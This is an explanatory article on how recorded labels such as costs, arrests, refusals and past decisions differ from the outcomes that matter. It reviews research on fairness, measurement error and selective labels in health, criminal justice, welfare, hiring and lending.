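When a decision doesn't affect the outcome, as when a model estimates the calories in a photographed meal, measurement error is the only one of the five problems that can arise. The other four matter for most loans, treatments and court decisions. For example, if a care program reduces heart attacks among its patients, a new model trained on their records may classify similar people as low-risk and not in need of the program.

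Guerdan and colleagues also divide model building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how the recorded data represent the goal. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict the resulting measure. The usual test, on people outside the training data, evaluates only the prediction step. Developers who adopt a recorded label as it is have still taken the measurement step, by assuming that the label equals the goal. Of 72 experiments on how people make decisions with algorithmic help, 66 made this assumption and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes.

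A label's errors can depend on past decisions. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, the same four researchers reanalyzed the health-cost data and found that the cost label's error rates differed between patients who had joined the program and those who had not. Among patients without high medical need, the label wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those outside the program and 64% of those in it. Among patients with high need, it missed 39% of those outside and 13% of those inside. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that closer supervision of enrolled patients raised their costs. Selection may also explain some of the difference, since the hospital had picked these patients partly for their high predicted costs.

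In the team's simulations, models that were trained on the true outcomes but ignored the effect of past decisions were right only 60% to 62% of the time. A method that corrected for both past decisions and label errors reached 73% to 75% when the researchers supplied the true error rates, but only 65% to 69% when it had to estimate them. When errors were equally common in both directions, a model that accounted for past decisions but did not correct label errors did better than the method that corrected for both. Developers therefore need some idea of how common the errors are in each direction before trying to correct them.

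### Fair on the proxy, unfair on the goal

Fairness tests usually use the same labels as accuracy tests. The cost model in the opening example would pass a calibration test, even though equal scores mean different levels of need in the two groups.

Equal error rates in predicting the proxy don't guarantee equal error rates in predicting the goal either. Suppose a company has 100 good male employees and 100 good female ones, and managers give good reviews to all of the men but only 60 of the women. A hiring model that picks 80% of the well-reviewed people of each sex looks fair. But if it has also learned to reject people like the 40 good women without good reviews, it picks 80 of the 100 good men and only 48 of the 100 good women.

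*A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* shows that even the best model anyone could train on a given proxy can be unfair with respect to the true outcome if the relationship between proxy and outcome differs by group. In a test on synthetic health insurance data, evaluation against the proxy hid this unfairness.

In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020), Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues tried to repair a cost-based score using data that Obermeyer's team had released. They first removed the direct effect of race by estimating how race related to the score and then scoring everyone as if they were Black. The racial gap in chronic conditions at a given score shrank slightly.

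They then treated health as a hidden variable that affects eight recorded measures, including costs, blood pressure and kidney function, and predicted that variable instead. This closed most of the gap. The model assumes that the measures are unrelated among patients who are equally healthy. This assumption could fail if, for example, people who rarely see a doctor have both low costs and few diagnoses. The test also somewhat favored the method, because chronic conditions were one of the eight measures.

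The same analysis suggests that the number of chronic conditions, a much better label than cost in the original study, may have a bias of its own. At equal estimated health, it differed considerably by race, as did costs, whereas kidney function and avoidable costs differed little. (Boeschoten and colleagues' text puts white patients' costs 21.9% higher at equal health, which agrees with the original study, but a note to their table implies that they were lower.)

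*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) finds that forcing a model to satisfy a fairness criterion on biased data can increase unfairness, and that some criteria withstand such bias better than others. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) compared several criteria on 14 standard datasets. The most robust was demographic parity, which requires the model to select the same share of each group. Its robustness is unsurprising because it ignores outcomes, but for the same reason it doesn't measure whether the model selected the right people.

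Fairness criteria that use outcomes were more fragile. For one dataset, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that up to 5% of labels could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing. In the worst case, a model trained to have equal error rates could be as unfair as the measure allows. Real errors may not follow this worst-case pattern, but no one can rule it out from the recorded data alone.

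### Assumptions about an unseen outcome

Applying the corollary on leaving inputs out requires two correlations. A developer can calculate the correlation between the input and the proxy from the records, but the other involves the true outcome, which is usually missing. Two analysts with the same arrest data can therefore disagree about whether to include the neighborhood, and each can be right given their own beliefs about how neighborhoods affect crime.

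The most direct response is to measure the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that a sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to show which inputs help. When even a small sample is impossible to collect, Guerdan and colleagues recommend training on one proxy and checking the predictions against others. They also recommend Chouldechova and colleagues' "Oracle Test", in which developers imagine predicting the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns would remain.

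Researchers can sometimes work out the error rates from outside knowledge. If a reliable medical test shows that certain patients don't have a disease, but the records list the disease for 10% of them, then α is 10%. If biopsies confirm the disease in other patients and the records list it for only 70% of them, β is 30%. This works if the error rates are the same for everyone else, which is the assumption most in doubt when researchers suspect label bias.

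Analysts can also ask how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for criminal risk scores and found that even small biases in arrest records could call findings about fairness into question. The results of such an analysis depend on its assumptions. When Fawkes and colleagues repeated part of this work, they found that adding one assumption, that label errors don't depend on a person's other characteristics, reduced a range of possible false negative rates to a single number. They warn that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security, and advise analysts to start with as few as possible.

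Recent methods combine several imperfect measurements. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) tries to recover the true outcome using other proxies that the source of bias does not affect. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses three or more sets of labels, possibly from different people or language models. It warns that ignoring label errors can bias later analysis even when over 90% of the labels are correct.

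Counting equations shows why three sets of labels is a natural minimum. Suppose each set of yes-or-no labels makes its errors independently of the others. With two sets, there are five unknowns: the true share of positive cases and two error rates for each set. The data provide only three independent facts, because the frequencies of the four possible answer combinations must sum to one. With three sets, there are seven unknowns and seven independent facts. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, and language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

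## Where else do recorded outcomes differ from the outcomes that matter?

The health algorithm's developers chose a label that insurance claims already recorded well. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how another team chose its target. One of the two researchers worked for six months as a data scientist at an American e-commerce company and interviewed its staff. A subsidiary of the company sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. The subsidiary's managers asked for better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The staff turned this request into a prediction problem in four steps.

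1. They agreed that a good lead is someone to whom a dealer can lend.
2. Dealers have different lending rules, so the team planned to predict which dealer would lend to which person. But few dealers shared their decisions, which left too little data.
3. Credit scores weigh heavily in those decisions, so the team decided to predict credit scores instead. The company had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525.
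4. Suppliers used different, overlapping ranges. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the target became whether someone's score was above 500.

Many people were in the 476–525 range, so the team did not know the labels for the cases where they mattered most. The best models did slightly better than a coin flip, and the company eventually halted the project. By then, a business analyst was blaming the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, and the explanation no longer included the difficulty of defining a good lead.

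Each step was reasonable, but together they changed who stood to gain. Matching people with dealers would have found most people a likely lender, but it would also have copied any bias in the dealers' past decisions. The cut-off would have discarded everyone below 500, including people like those some dealers had lent to before. Passi and Barocas saw no explicit debate about these consequences. They chose this project because its choices were especially visible, but they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company.

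### Arrests and crimes

Criminal risk scores predict arrests, although courts want to predict crimes. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) measured the gap by combining police records with a national survey in which people report crimes against them. They estimate that about half of violent offenses become known to the police and one in five leads to an arrest.

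A label that misses most crimes could still rank people correctly if it missed the same share for everyone. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

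| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the difference in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from geography. In Memphis, 89% of simple-assault offenders were Black, and 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, 57% of offenders were Black, and 54% of assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but in the combined figures the arrest rate was 15 percentage points lower for Black offenders.

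The records don't show why arrest rates are lower where more offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, or departments may record crimes differently. Whatever the reason, a risk score trained on re-arrests in both cities would tend to underestimate the risk of violence from people in Memphis. It would also underestimate the risk from rapists, since rape rarely leads to an arrest.

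The 2023 study found that racial differences in arrest for violent crime were mostly small after adjusting for unreported crimes and the circumstances of each offense. Robbery was an exception, since white offenders were still more likely to be arrested. Arrests for violence may therefore be tolerable for comparing racial groups on average, but poor for comparing people in different cities.

The bias runs the other way for drug offenses and drunk driving. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) analyzed surveys in which Black and Hispanic men who admitted these offenses were more likely than white men to have been arrested. To see how such differences affect risk scores, the paper calculated four scores for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than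 white people of similar age, sex and arrest record.

The team then estimated the crimes missing from the records:

crimes = arrests ÷ arrest rate.

For example, ten arrests imply 200 crimes if 5% of crimes lead to an arrest, but only 100 if 10% do. The researchers used a simulation to assign the missing crimes to individuals, then compared people with similar numbers of crimes. The gap between Black and white people grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. No public data can show who committed the missing crimes, but the gap remained when the team varied its assumptions. The gap did not grow for Hispanic people, for whom the survey data were weaker.

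### Refused payments and welfare fraud

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen requests for advances, which support people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. DWP's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the output as the probability that a request is fraudulent. It describes the target only as "based on historic Advances outcome data" and withholds most other details.

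DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives more detail on how the department judges the predictions. An official reviews every request that the model flags, and the department counts each one the official refuses to pay as confirmed fraud. But an official might also refuse because an honest claimant made a mistake or lacked a document. The assessment doesn't report how often this happens. The department's estimate of its losses on advances, between £0 and £60 million a year, also combines fraud with error.

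Some problems are visible even if we treat officials' refusals as correct. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but officials refused their flagged requests only 0.58 times as often. The model evidently flagged older people too often, and the department said it would retrain the model.

The figures for nationality are harder to interpret. The model flagged people from outside the UK 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and officials refused the flagged requests from both groups at nearly the same rate. The model could have been equally accurate for both groups, or officials could have wrongly refused foreign claimants more often, perhaps because their documents were unfamiliar, which would make unjustified flags look correct. These statistics aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

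Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal analysis from February 2024 had already found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. A watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain looked into the matter and closed it in August 2026, with an assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)). That assurance doesn't settle whether the model's results are biased by nationality, because the health algorithm produced racial bias without using race.

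The department sensibly hides the risk score and the model's flags from officials, so they can't simply defer to the model. Officials also review a random sample of low-risk requests. By the department's count, the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as random selection, so it predicts refusals fairly well. The department could test how well refusals indicate fraud by having a second official review some of the same cases without knowing the first decision, and by tracking the outcomes of appeals.

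### Past decisions and merit

Employers and universities want people who will do well, but they can observe performance only for those they accept. Many models therefore learn to imitate past decisions instead. The best-known example is an internal recruiting tool at Amazon that penalized résumés containing words such as "women's," as in "women's chess club." The usual explanation is that Amazon's past hiring favored men and the tool learned to do the same.

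*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) offers another explanation: the tool may have lacked relevant information. Suppose the men who apply for a job happen to have more experience with a certain programming language, and the model cannot detect this experience. It may then infer the experience from signs of gender, which would penalize women even if every past decision had been fair. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right for Amazon. The remedy for biased labels may be to use fewer inputs, as in the neighborhood example, while the remedy for missing information is to use more.

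The researchers studied both problems using 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of *b* points. The models learned from text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. To measure bias, the researchers changed the names, pronouns and other gendered details in the applications and compared the predictions. The results approximately followed this formula:

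men's advantage = −0.64 + 2*b* × 0.91.

The gap that the researchers added between men's and women's labels is 2*b*. The factor 0.91 is how much the estimated probability that the applicant was a man changed when the gendered details were changed, and it is close to 1 because the embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly. If *b* is 1, presenting an applicant as a man adds about 1.2 points to the predicted score.

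The first term, −0.64, is the one that bears on Amazon. It means that the models favored women by 0.64 points when the researchers had added no bias. The officers' scores showed no significant gender gap among applicants who were similar on the program's criteria. The researchers therefore suspect that the embeddings missed relevant qualities that are more common among women, so the models used gender as a proxy for them. The estimate is imprecise (±0.56), but it supports the idea that missing information can produce bias on its own.

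Removing gendered words was an imperfect remedy because a model could still infer gender from the edited applications with an AUC of 0.81. A rubric worked better. Language models scored each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered important, and the prediction model received only these scores. Changing the gendered details then had almost no effect, and the selected applicants had higher true scores than those chosen by the other methods. Adding the embeddings back improved predictions of the biased label but worsened predictions of the true score, which is consistent with the theorem on leaving inputs out.

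The test favored the rubric because the admissions staff whose scores served as the ground truth also helped write the criteria. A rubric can't correct a bias toward one of its own items. When the team simulated a bias toward economics, business and engineering majors, the quality of the selected class fell as the bias grew.

### Engagement and what users want

Social media companies want to show people posts that they value, and they can record clicks, likes, replies and shares by the billion. These measures of engagement can differ from what people value, since someone may reply to a post because it is infuriating. They are still attractive labels because they reflect what people do rather than just what they say in surveys.

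Milli and colleagues (2025) tested the difference in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited about 800 Twitter users and collected posts from each person's feed as ranked by Twitter's algorithm, along with the latest posts from accounts the person followed. The users then rated the posts, including on whether they wanted to see them.

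Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement was a somewhat useful proxy for what they wanted. But that average hides the failure of engagement as a proxy for political posts, where users did not prefer the algorithm's choices. Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The algorithm's selections were also more hostile to the other side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

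The researchers also tried ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry and hostile content, but it may have reinforced echo chambers by showing people more posts from their own side. Stated preferences are also a proxy. People may say they want serious news because it sounds respectable, and then enjoy the gossip. The audit shows that the two measures differ for political posts, but a company still has to decide whether to serve the preferences users show by clicking or the ones they state in surveys.

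### Radiologists' grades and knee pain

Doctors assess osteoarthritis of the knee partly by grading X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and reflects features such as bony growths and narrowing of the joint. Researchers developed it in the 1950s, mainly by studying white British patients. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may miss some of the damage.

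Pierson and colleagues (2021) compared these explanations in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*. They used X-rays from a large American study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a model to predict how much pain each patient reported in the X-rayed knee, rather than to reproduce the radiologists' grades, oversights included. The model's only input was the image, so a patient's stress could affect its predictions only if the stress left some trace in the X-ray.

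Adjusting for radiologists' severity grades reduced the racial gap in pain by 9%, while adjusting for the model's predictions reduced it by 43%. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The researchers concluded that much of the unexplained pain came from something in the knee that the standard grades do not capture.

Both the label and the training data mattered. Models trained on a racially and economically diverse set of patients reduced the unexplained gap more than models trained on a less diverse set.

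Another possible explanation is that the model recognized patients' race, which Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that image models can do from several kinds of X-ray. Such a model could predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage, and this would also shrink the unexplained gap. A useful check is whether the predictions can tell a patient's more painful knee from the less painful one, since the patient's race and stresses are the same for both.

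Whether reported pain is a better target than a radiologist's grade depends on the goal. If the goal is to relieve pain, the patient's report is the closest available measure, because the patient is the one who feels the pain. The report still contains errors, since people use pain scales differently and their answers vary with mood and sleep. If the goal is to measure cartilage loss, reported pain is an indirect measure, and a radiologist's grade or an MRI scan may be better.

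The model estimates the part of reported pain that can be predicted from an X-ray, and it leaves most of the variation in pain unexplained. A low prediction is therefore no reason to disbelieve a patient who reports severe pain.

Doctors use severity when deciding who should get a knee replacement, and Pierson and colleagues suggest that their measure could make access to surgery fairer. Showing this would require further evidence, because surgery would not necessarily help a painful knee. Patients in a research study also have little reason to exaggerate, but they might answer differently if their reports helped determine who received an operation.

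### When the people who label data disagree

Radiologists who learned the same scale might agree on every grade and all miss the same source of pain. Disagreement is easier to detect, and developers commonly treat it as noise, taking a majority vote and discarding the rest. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, instead treat each label as a measurement with several sources of error:

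label = true value + difficulty of the item + annotator's tendency + momentary error.

An ambiguous sentence can mislead everyone. An annotator without medical knowledge may repeatedly misjudge claims about vitamins. A tired annotator may give a wrong answer today and the right one tomorrow. (For yes-or-no labels, the terms add up to a score that determines the probability of a correct answer.)

But two careful people can also disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and neither has made a mistake. To allow for this, the framework can replace the single true value with one for each annotator:

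annotator's true value = shared meaning + personal interpretation.

One way to separate error from real disagreement is to ask people to review their own work. In one dataset, four annotators each labeled 500 pairs of sentences, saying whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An answer that its own annotator rejected was probably a mistake, while one that only the other annotators rejected may reflect a different understanding of the sentences.

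Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of receiving a label that differed from the consensus. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous. But annotators were also less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items than on others, so many of the differing labels were probably not careless mistakes.

The annotators accepted roughly 90% of the answers they judged. Chew and colleagues divided the variation in these judgments among four sources: the judge's strictness (a variance of 1.16), the item (0.94), the specific pairing of judge and annotator (0.23), and the annotator who gave the label (0.02). They conclude that individual truths fit the task better than a single truth does.

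That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A strict judge may share a lenient judge's interpretation but demand a better explanation. The pairings are the clearest sign that some people share an interpretation, but they account for only about a tenth of the total. The researchers acknowledge that two people can also agree because they use the same faulty shortcut. With only four annotators, it is hard to tell these possibilities apart.

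What a developer should do about annotator disagreement depends on its cause. Clearer instructions can help when items are confusing, and training or a second reading can help when annotators make mistakes. None of these will help much when people understand the construct differently. If 60% of annotators find a comment offensive and 40% do not, a majority vote records it as offensive, as if everyone had agreed. Using the 60% as the label preserves the disagreement, but it describes only the people who were asked. A different group might have split the other way.

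## What can be learned when outcomes are recorded only for some people?

A bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so its records contain no repayment label for that person. What a developer can learn from the labeled records depends on why the other labels are missing.

### Three kinds of missing data

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore why data are missing. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates with the example of a weighing scale.

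Data are *missing completely at random* if every value has the same chance of being missing, as when a scale's batteries run out. The lost readings are on average like the others, so losing them makes the estimated average less precise but does not bias it.

Data are *missing at random* if the chance that a value is missing depends only on recorded information. In an invented example, a clinic weighs 100 patients on a hard floor, who average 70 kg, and 100 on a carpet, who average 80 kg. The scale works for everyone on the hard floor but fails for a random half of the patients on the carpet. The 150 readings average 73.3 kg, although the true average is 75 kg. If the clinic recorded the surface each time, an analyst can count every carpet reading twice and get 75 kg. This correction is called inverse probability weighting because each reading is weighted by one divided by its chance of being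 recorded.

Data are *missing not at random* if their absence depends on the missing values themselves, even after allowing for everything recorded. For example, the scale might fail more often for heavier people on each floor. Weighting by floor would not correct this, and the analyst could not detect it from the readings alone, because a lighter group of patients could have produced the same readings. The analyst can look for more information about why values are missing, or repeat the analysis under different assumptions about them.

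These terms are confusing, since data "missing at random" can have systematic gaps. Statisticians have also used them inconsistently, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) show in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* Rubin did not use the term "missing completely at random" in his paper, and his condition for "missing at random" concerned only the gaps in the dataset at hand. Most later authors apply the condition to every dataset that the same process could have produced. Two statisticians once disagreed over whether a dataset with no gaps was missing at random, because they were using different definitions.

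### Selective labels

Bail decisions produce *selective labels*, outcomes recorded only for people who received a certain decision. A court can observe whether a defendant released before trial misses a hearing or is arrested again, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Lenders, employers and doctors have the same problem with the people they reject or don't test.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 600 default. The recorded default rate is 10%. If 120 of the 400 rejected applicants would also have defaulted, the true rate among all applicants is 18%. The lender knows everything in the following equation except the last term:

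true rate = 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × default rate among the rejected.

That term could be anything from 0% to 100%, so with no further assumptions the data show only that the true rate is between 6% and 46%. The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the outcomes are missing, and a larger sample with the same share missing would not narrow it.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's errors. If a lender approves 60% of applicants and a model misclassifies 8% of those approved, its error rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 4.8% to 44.8%. Developers usually hold out some of the labeled cases for testing, but these are also approved applicants, so a good result doesn't show how the model will perform on people the lender used to reject.

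Suppose loan officers approve people with low incomes only if an employer vouches for them, but the records don't show who was vouched for. Of the low-income applicants they approve, 8% default. A model trained on the records will predict an 8% risk for every low-income applicant, and the prediction will look accurate on held-out cases because employers vouched for those people too. If the lender then relies on the model alone, it will also approve low-income applicants for whom no employer would vouch, and perhaps 35% of those applicants will default.

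### Bail decisions in New York

More than 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model could choose whom to detain better than judges do. They studied 758,027 release decisions in New York City. They trained a model on the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, which was the risk judges had to consider under state law.

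In a simulation, the researchers ranked defendants by predicted risk and jailed the riskiest. This reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. But the simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The results are too optimistic if judges jailed them for good reasons that the records omit, such as what a defendant said in court.

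Another analysis in the study avoids this assumption by comparing lenient and strict judges. Within each courthouse and period, chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 fail to appear, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 14 fail to appear. Outcomes are recorded for everyone either judge released, so the researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and use the model to select the 10 with the highest predicted risk to be jailed. If 7 of those 10 had failed to appear, 11 failures remain among the other 80, compared with 14 among the strict judge's 80.

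The second most lenient fifth of New York's judges jailed about 7 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had about 10% fewer failures to appear. Using predicted risk to choose the same number of additional people to jail would have reduced failures to appear by about 20%.

This method can only test policies stricter than those of the most lenient judges, because nobody knows how the defendants whom even those judges jailed would have behaved. The lenient judges may also have improved the model's results by jailing some dangerous defendants it would have missed. The comparison therefore supports using a lenient judge and a model together, but does not show that a model would do as well on its own.

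Ashesh Rambachan later examined New York judges' predictions using 758,027 release decisions (a figure from The Jerusalem Post). Courthouse News reports his estimate that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, so the true share could be higher. This supports the view that better predictions could help.

### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a blocked coronary artery. Their data covered 246,265 visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a test in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients were then treated, which the researchers counted as a positive result. Their model predicted this result from 16,405 facts available at the start of the visit.

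Unnecessary tests were fairly easy to find because their results were recorded. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which is usually considered good value. But the figure was $1,352,466 for the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk and $46,017 for the fifth with the highest.

It was harder to tell whether doctors had failed to test patients who needed it. The model ranked the tested patients well, since 1% of those in the lowest-risk tenth tested positive, compared with 55% in the highest. But its predictions, taken at face value, implied 2,738 positive results among untested high-risk patients, while doctors had found only 266 in the same held-out data.

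The researchers considered the larger number implausible because doctors had information that the model lacked, such as how ill a patient looked. They checked this using electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that were available for some patients. Adding the ECG lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients, including all of the highest-risk patients who had not been tested. The original model had therefore performed well on the labeled patients but considerably overestimated the risk of many others.

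Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at whether patients died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days, an outcome that did not depend on testing. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test if this risk exceeds 2%. Among untested patients in the highest of ten risk bands, 15.6% had such an event, though this band contained only 0.15% of untested patients. The true rate may be higher, because the hospital's records did not include non-fatal problems treated in other health systems.

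The doctors might have recognized the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. To check, the researchers excluded everyone who had received an ECG, since doctors order one at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among the remaining high-risk patients, 4.3% had a serious event, still above the 2% threshold. This is good evidence that doctors overlooked some patients, but it does not prove that testing them would have helped.

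To check this, the researchers compared patients who arrived during different shifts, because some triage teams' patients were more likely to get a test. Across all patients, more testing had no clear effect on health. But among high-risk patients, deaths within a year were about 2.5 percentage points lower in the shifts that tested most than in those that tested least. Attributing these results to testing assumes that the shifts received similar patients and differed in no other way that affected survival.

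The estimated effect on deaths looks too large, although its direction fits the other evidence. In the researchers' example of high-risk patients arriving on a Monday evening, 19.9% were tested in the tenth of shifts with the most testing and 16.8% in the tenth with the least. Three more tests per 100 patients are unlikely to prevent two or three deaths. The comparison also provides no information about patients who would not have been tested on any shift.

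### Extrapolating from labeled cases

The simplest remedy for selective labels is to train a model on the approved cases and apply it to everyone, perhaps with inverse probability weighting. This requires two conditions:

1. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision is unrelated to the outcome. The labels are then missing at random.
2. People with every combination of characteristics have some chance of approval. Statisticians call this condition overlap or positivity.

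De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that with selective labels it is rarely reasonable to assume overlap, meaning that every type of person has some chance of having their outcome recorded. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants accused of murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Overlap matters because if a lender approves 5% of a certain type of applicant, each approved applicant can represent 20 of that type. If the lender approves none, the model's prediction for that type is based entirely on other types of applicants and may be wrong.

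It is hard to have both a complete record of the reasons for each decision and outcomes for the full range of applicants. If a lender rejects everyone below a fixed income, the reason for every rejection is on record, but there are no outcomes for people below the cut-off. Giving loan officers discretion may produce some outcomes for this group, but the officers are then probably using information that isn't in the records.

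### Learning from expert agreement

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts where outcomes are missing. If experts almost always reject a certain kind of case, the method assumes that they are right. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are on record for every case.
2. Find the unlabeled cases in which this model gives less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome, and label them as negative.
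3. Train the final model on these cases together with the real outcomes.

The researchers tested the method on data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Hotline workers decide which reports to investigate. The model predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, which the county learns only for investigated cases. On the real data, the method made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few reports that workers were almost certain to reject.

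The method did help on partly artificial data in which workers were right about every report they rejected. On these data, a model trained only on observed outcomes wrongly gave high risk scores to many reports that workers had confidently rejected, and tests on the labeled cases did not reveal this. The size of the improvement is not evidence about real hotlines, because the researchers built the workers' accuracy into the data.

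Most organizations record only one expert's opinion of each case, so agreement between experts can't be observed directly. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, infer it by checking how many experts influence a prediction through their past decisions. If removing one worker's decisions would change the prediction a lot, the apparent agreement may be only that worker's habit. In the hotline data, this approach also helped the model find children whom workers considered at high risk but whose cases did not lead to foster care. The approach can therefore correct for a label that is too narrow as well as for missing labels.

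The 2021 paper acknowledges that experts can agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice, and that the data alone can't rule this out. The heart-attack study suggests this danger is real. The best model for predicting which patients doctors tested used 49 variables, while the best model for predicting the test results used 224. If doctors consistently overlook the same warning signs, a model that learns from their agreement would overlook them too.

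### Using several decision-makers

Differences in leniency can help compare judges with a model, and they can also help estimate missing outcomes. Suppose a second loan officer sees 1,000 applicants similar to those in the earlier example but approves 800 of them, of whom 120 default. Only 20% of the outcomes are missing, so the default rate among all 1,000 must be between 12% and 32%. With the first officer's decisions, the range was 6% to 46%.

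Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, analyze when such differences can give an exact answer. The officers must differ in how readily they approve similar people, and chance must determine who sees whom, at least among applicants with the same recorded characteristics. For two officers, their formula is

default rate = difference in defaults per applicant ÷ difference in approval rates.

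In the example, this gives (12% − 6%) ÷ (80% − 60%) = 30%, far above the true rate of 18%. The formula also assumes that the difference in leniency is unrelated to any hidden risk. That assumption fails here because both officers approve many of the safest applicants, so the second officer is more lenient mainly toward riskier ones. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong and also develop methods that work with a range of possible default rates.

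### Bounds

An analyst can sometimes decide without narrowing the range to a single number. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study whether an organization could replace its algorithm with a better one when many outcomes are missing. The question matters legally in the United States, where an employment practice that disadvantages one group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

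They fill in the missing outcomes in the current algorithm's favor, assuming it was right about every unlabeled person. Suppose the current algorithm and an alternative disagree about 100 applicants, of whom 70 have recorded outcomes. The alternative is right for 55 of the 70 and the current algorithm for the other 15. Counting the current algorithm as right for the 30 without recorded outcomes brings its total to 45, still fewer than 55, so the alternative is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are. If the alternative had been right for only 45 of the 70, the same assumption would have given the current algorithm 55, and the comparison would have been inconclusive.

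Liu and colleagues prove that checking this one way of filling in the outcomes is enough to show whether the current algorithm could be among the best available. An algorithm is among the best if no alternative improves its accuracy for one group, or its fairness, without making something else worse. If the current one fails the check, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups, and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

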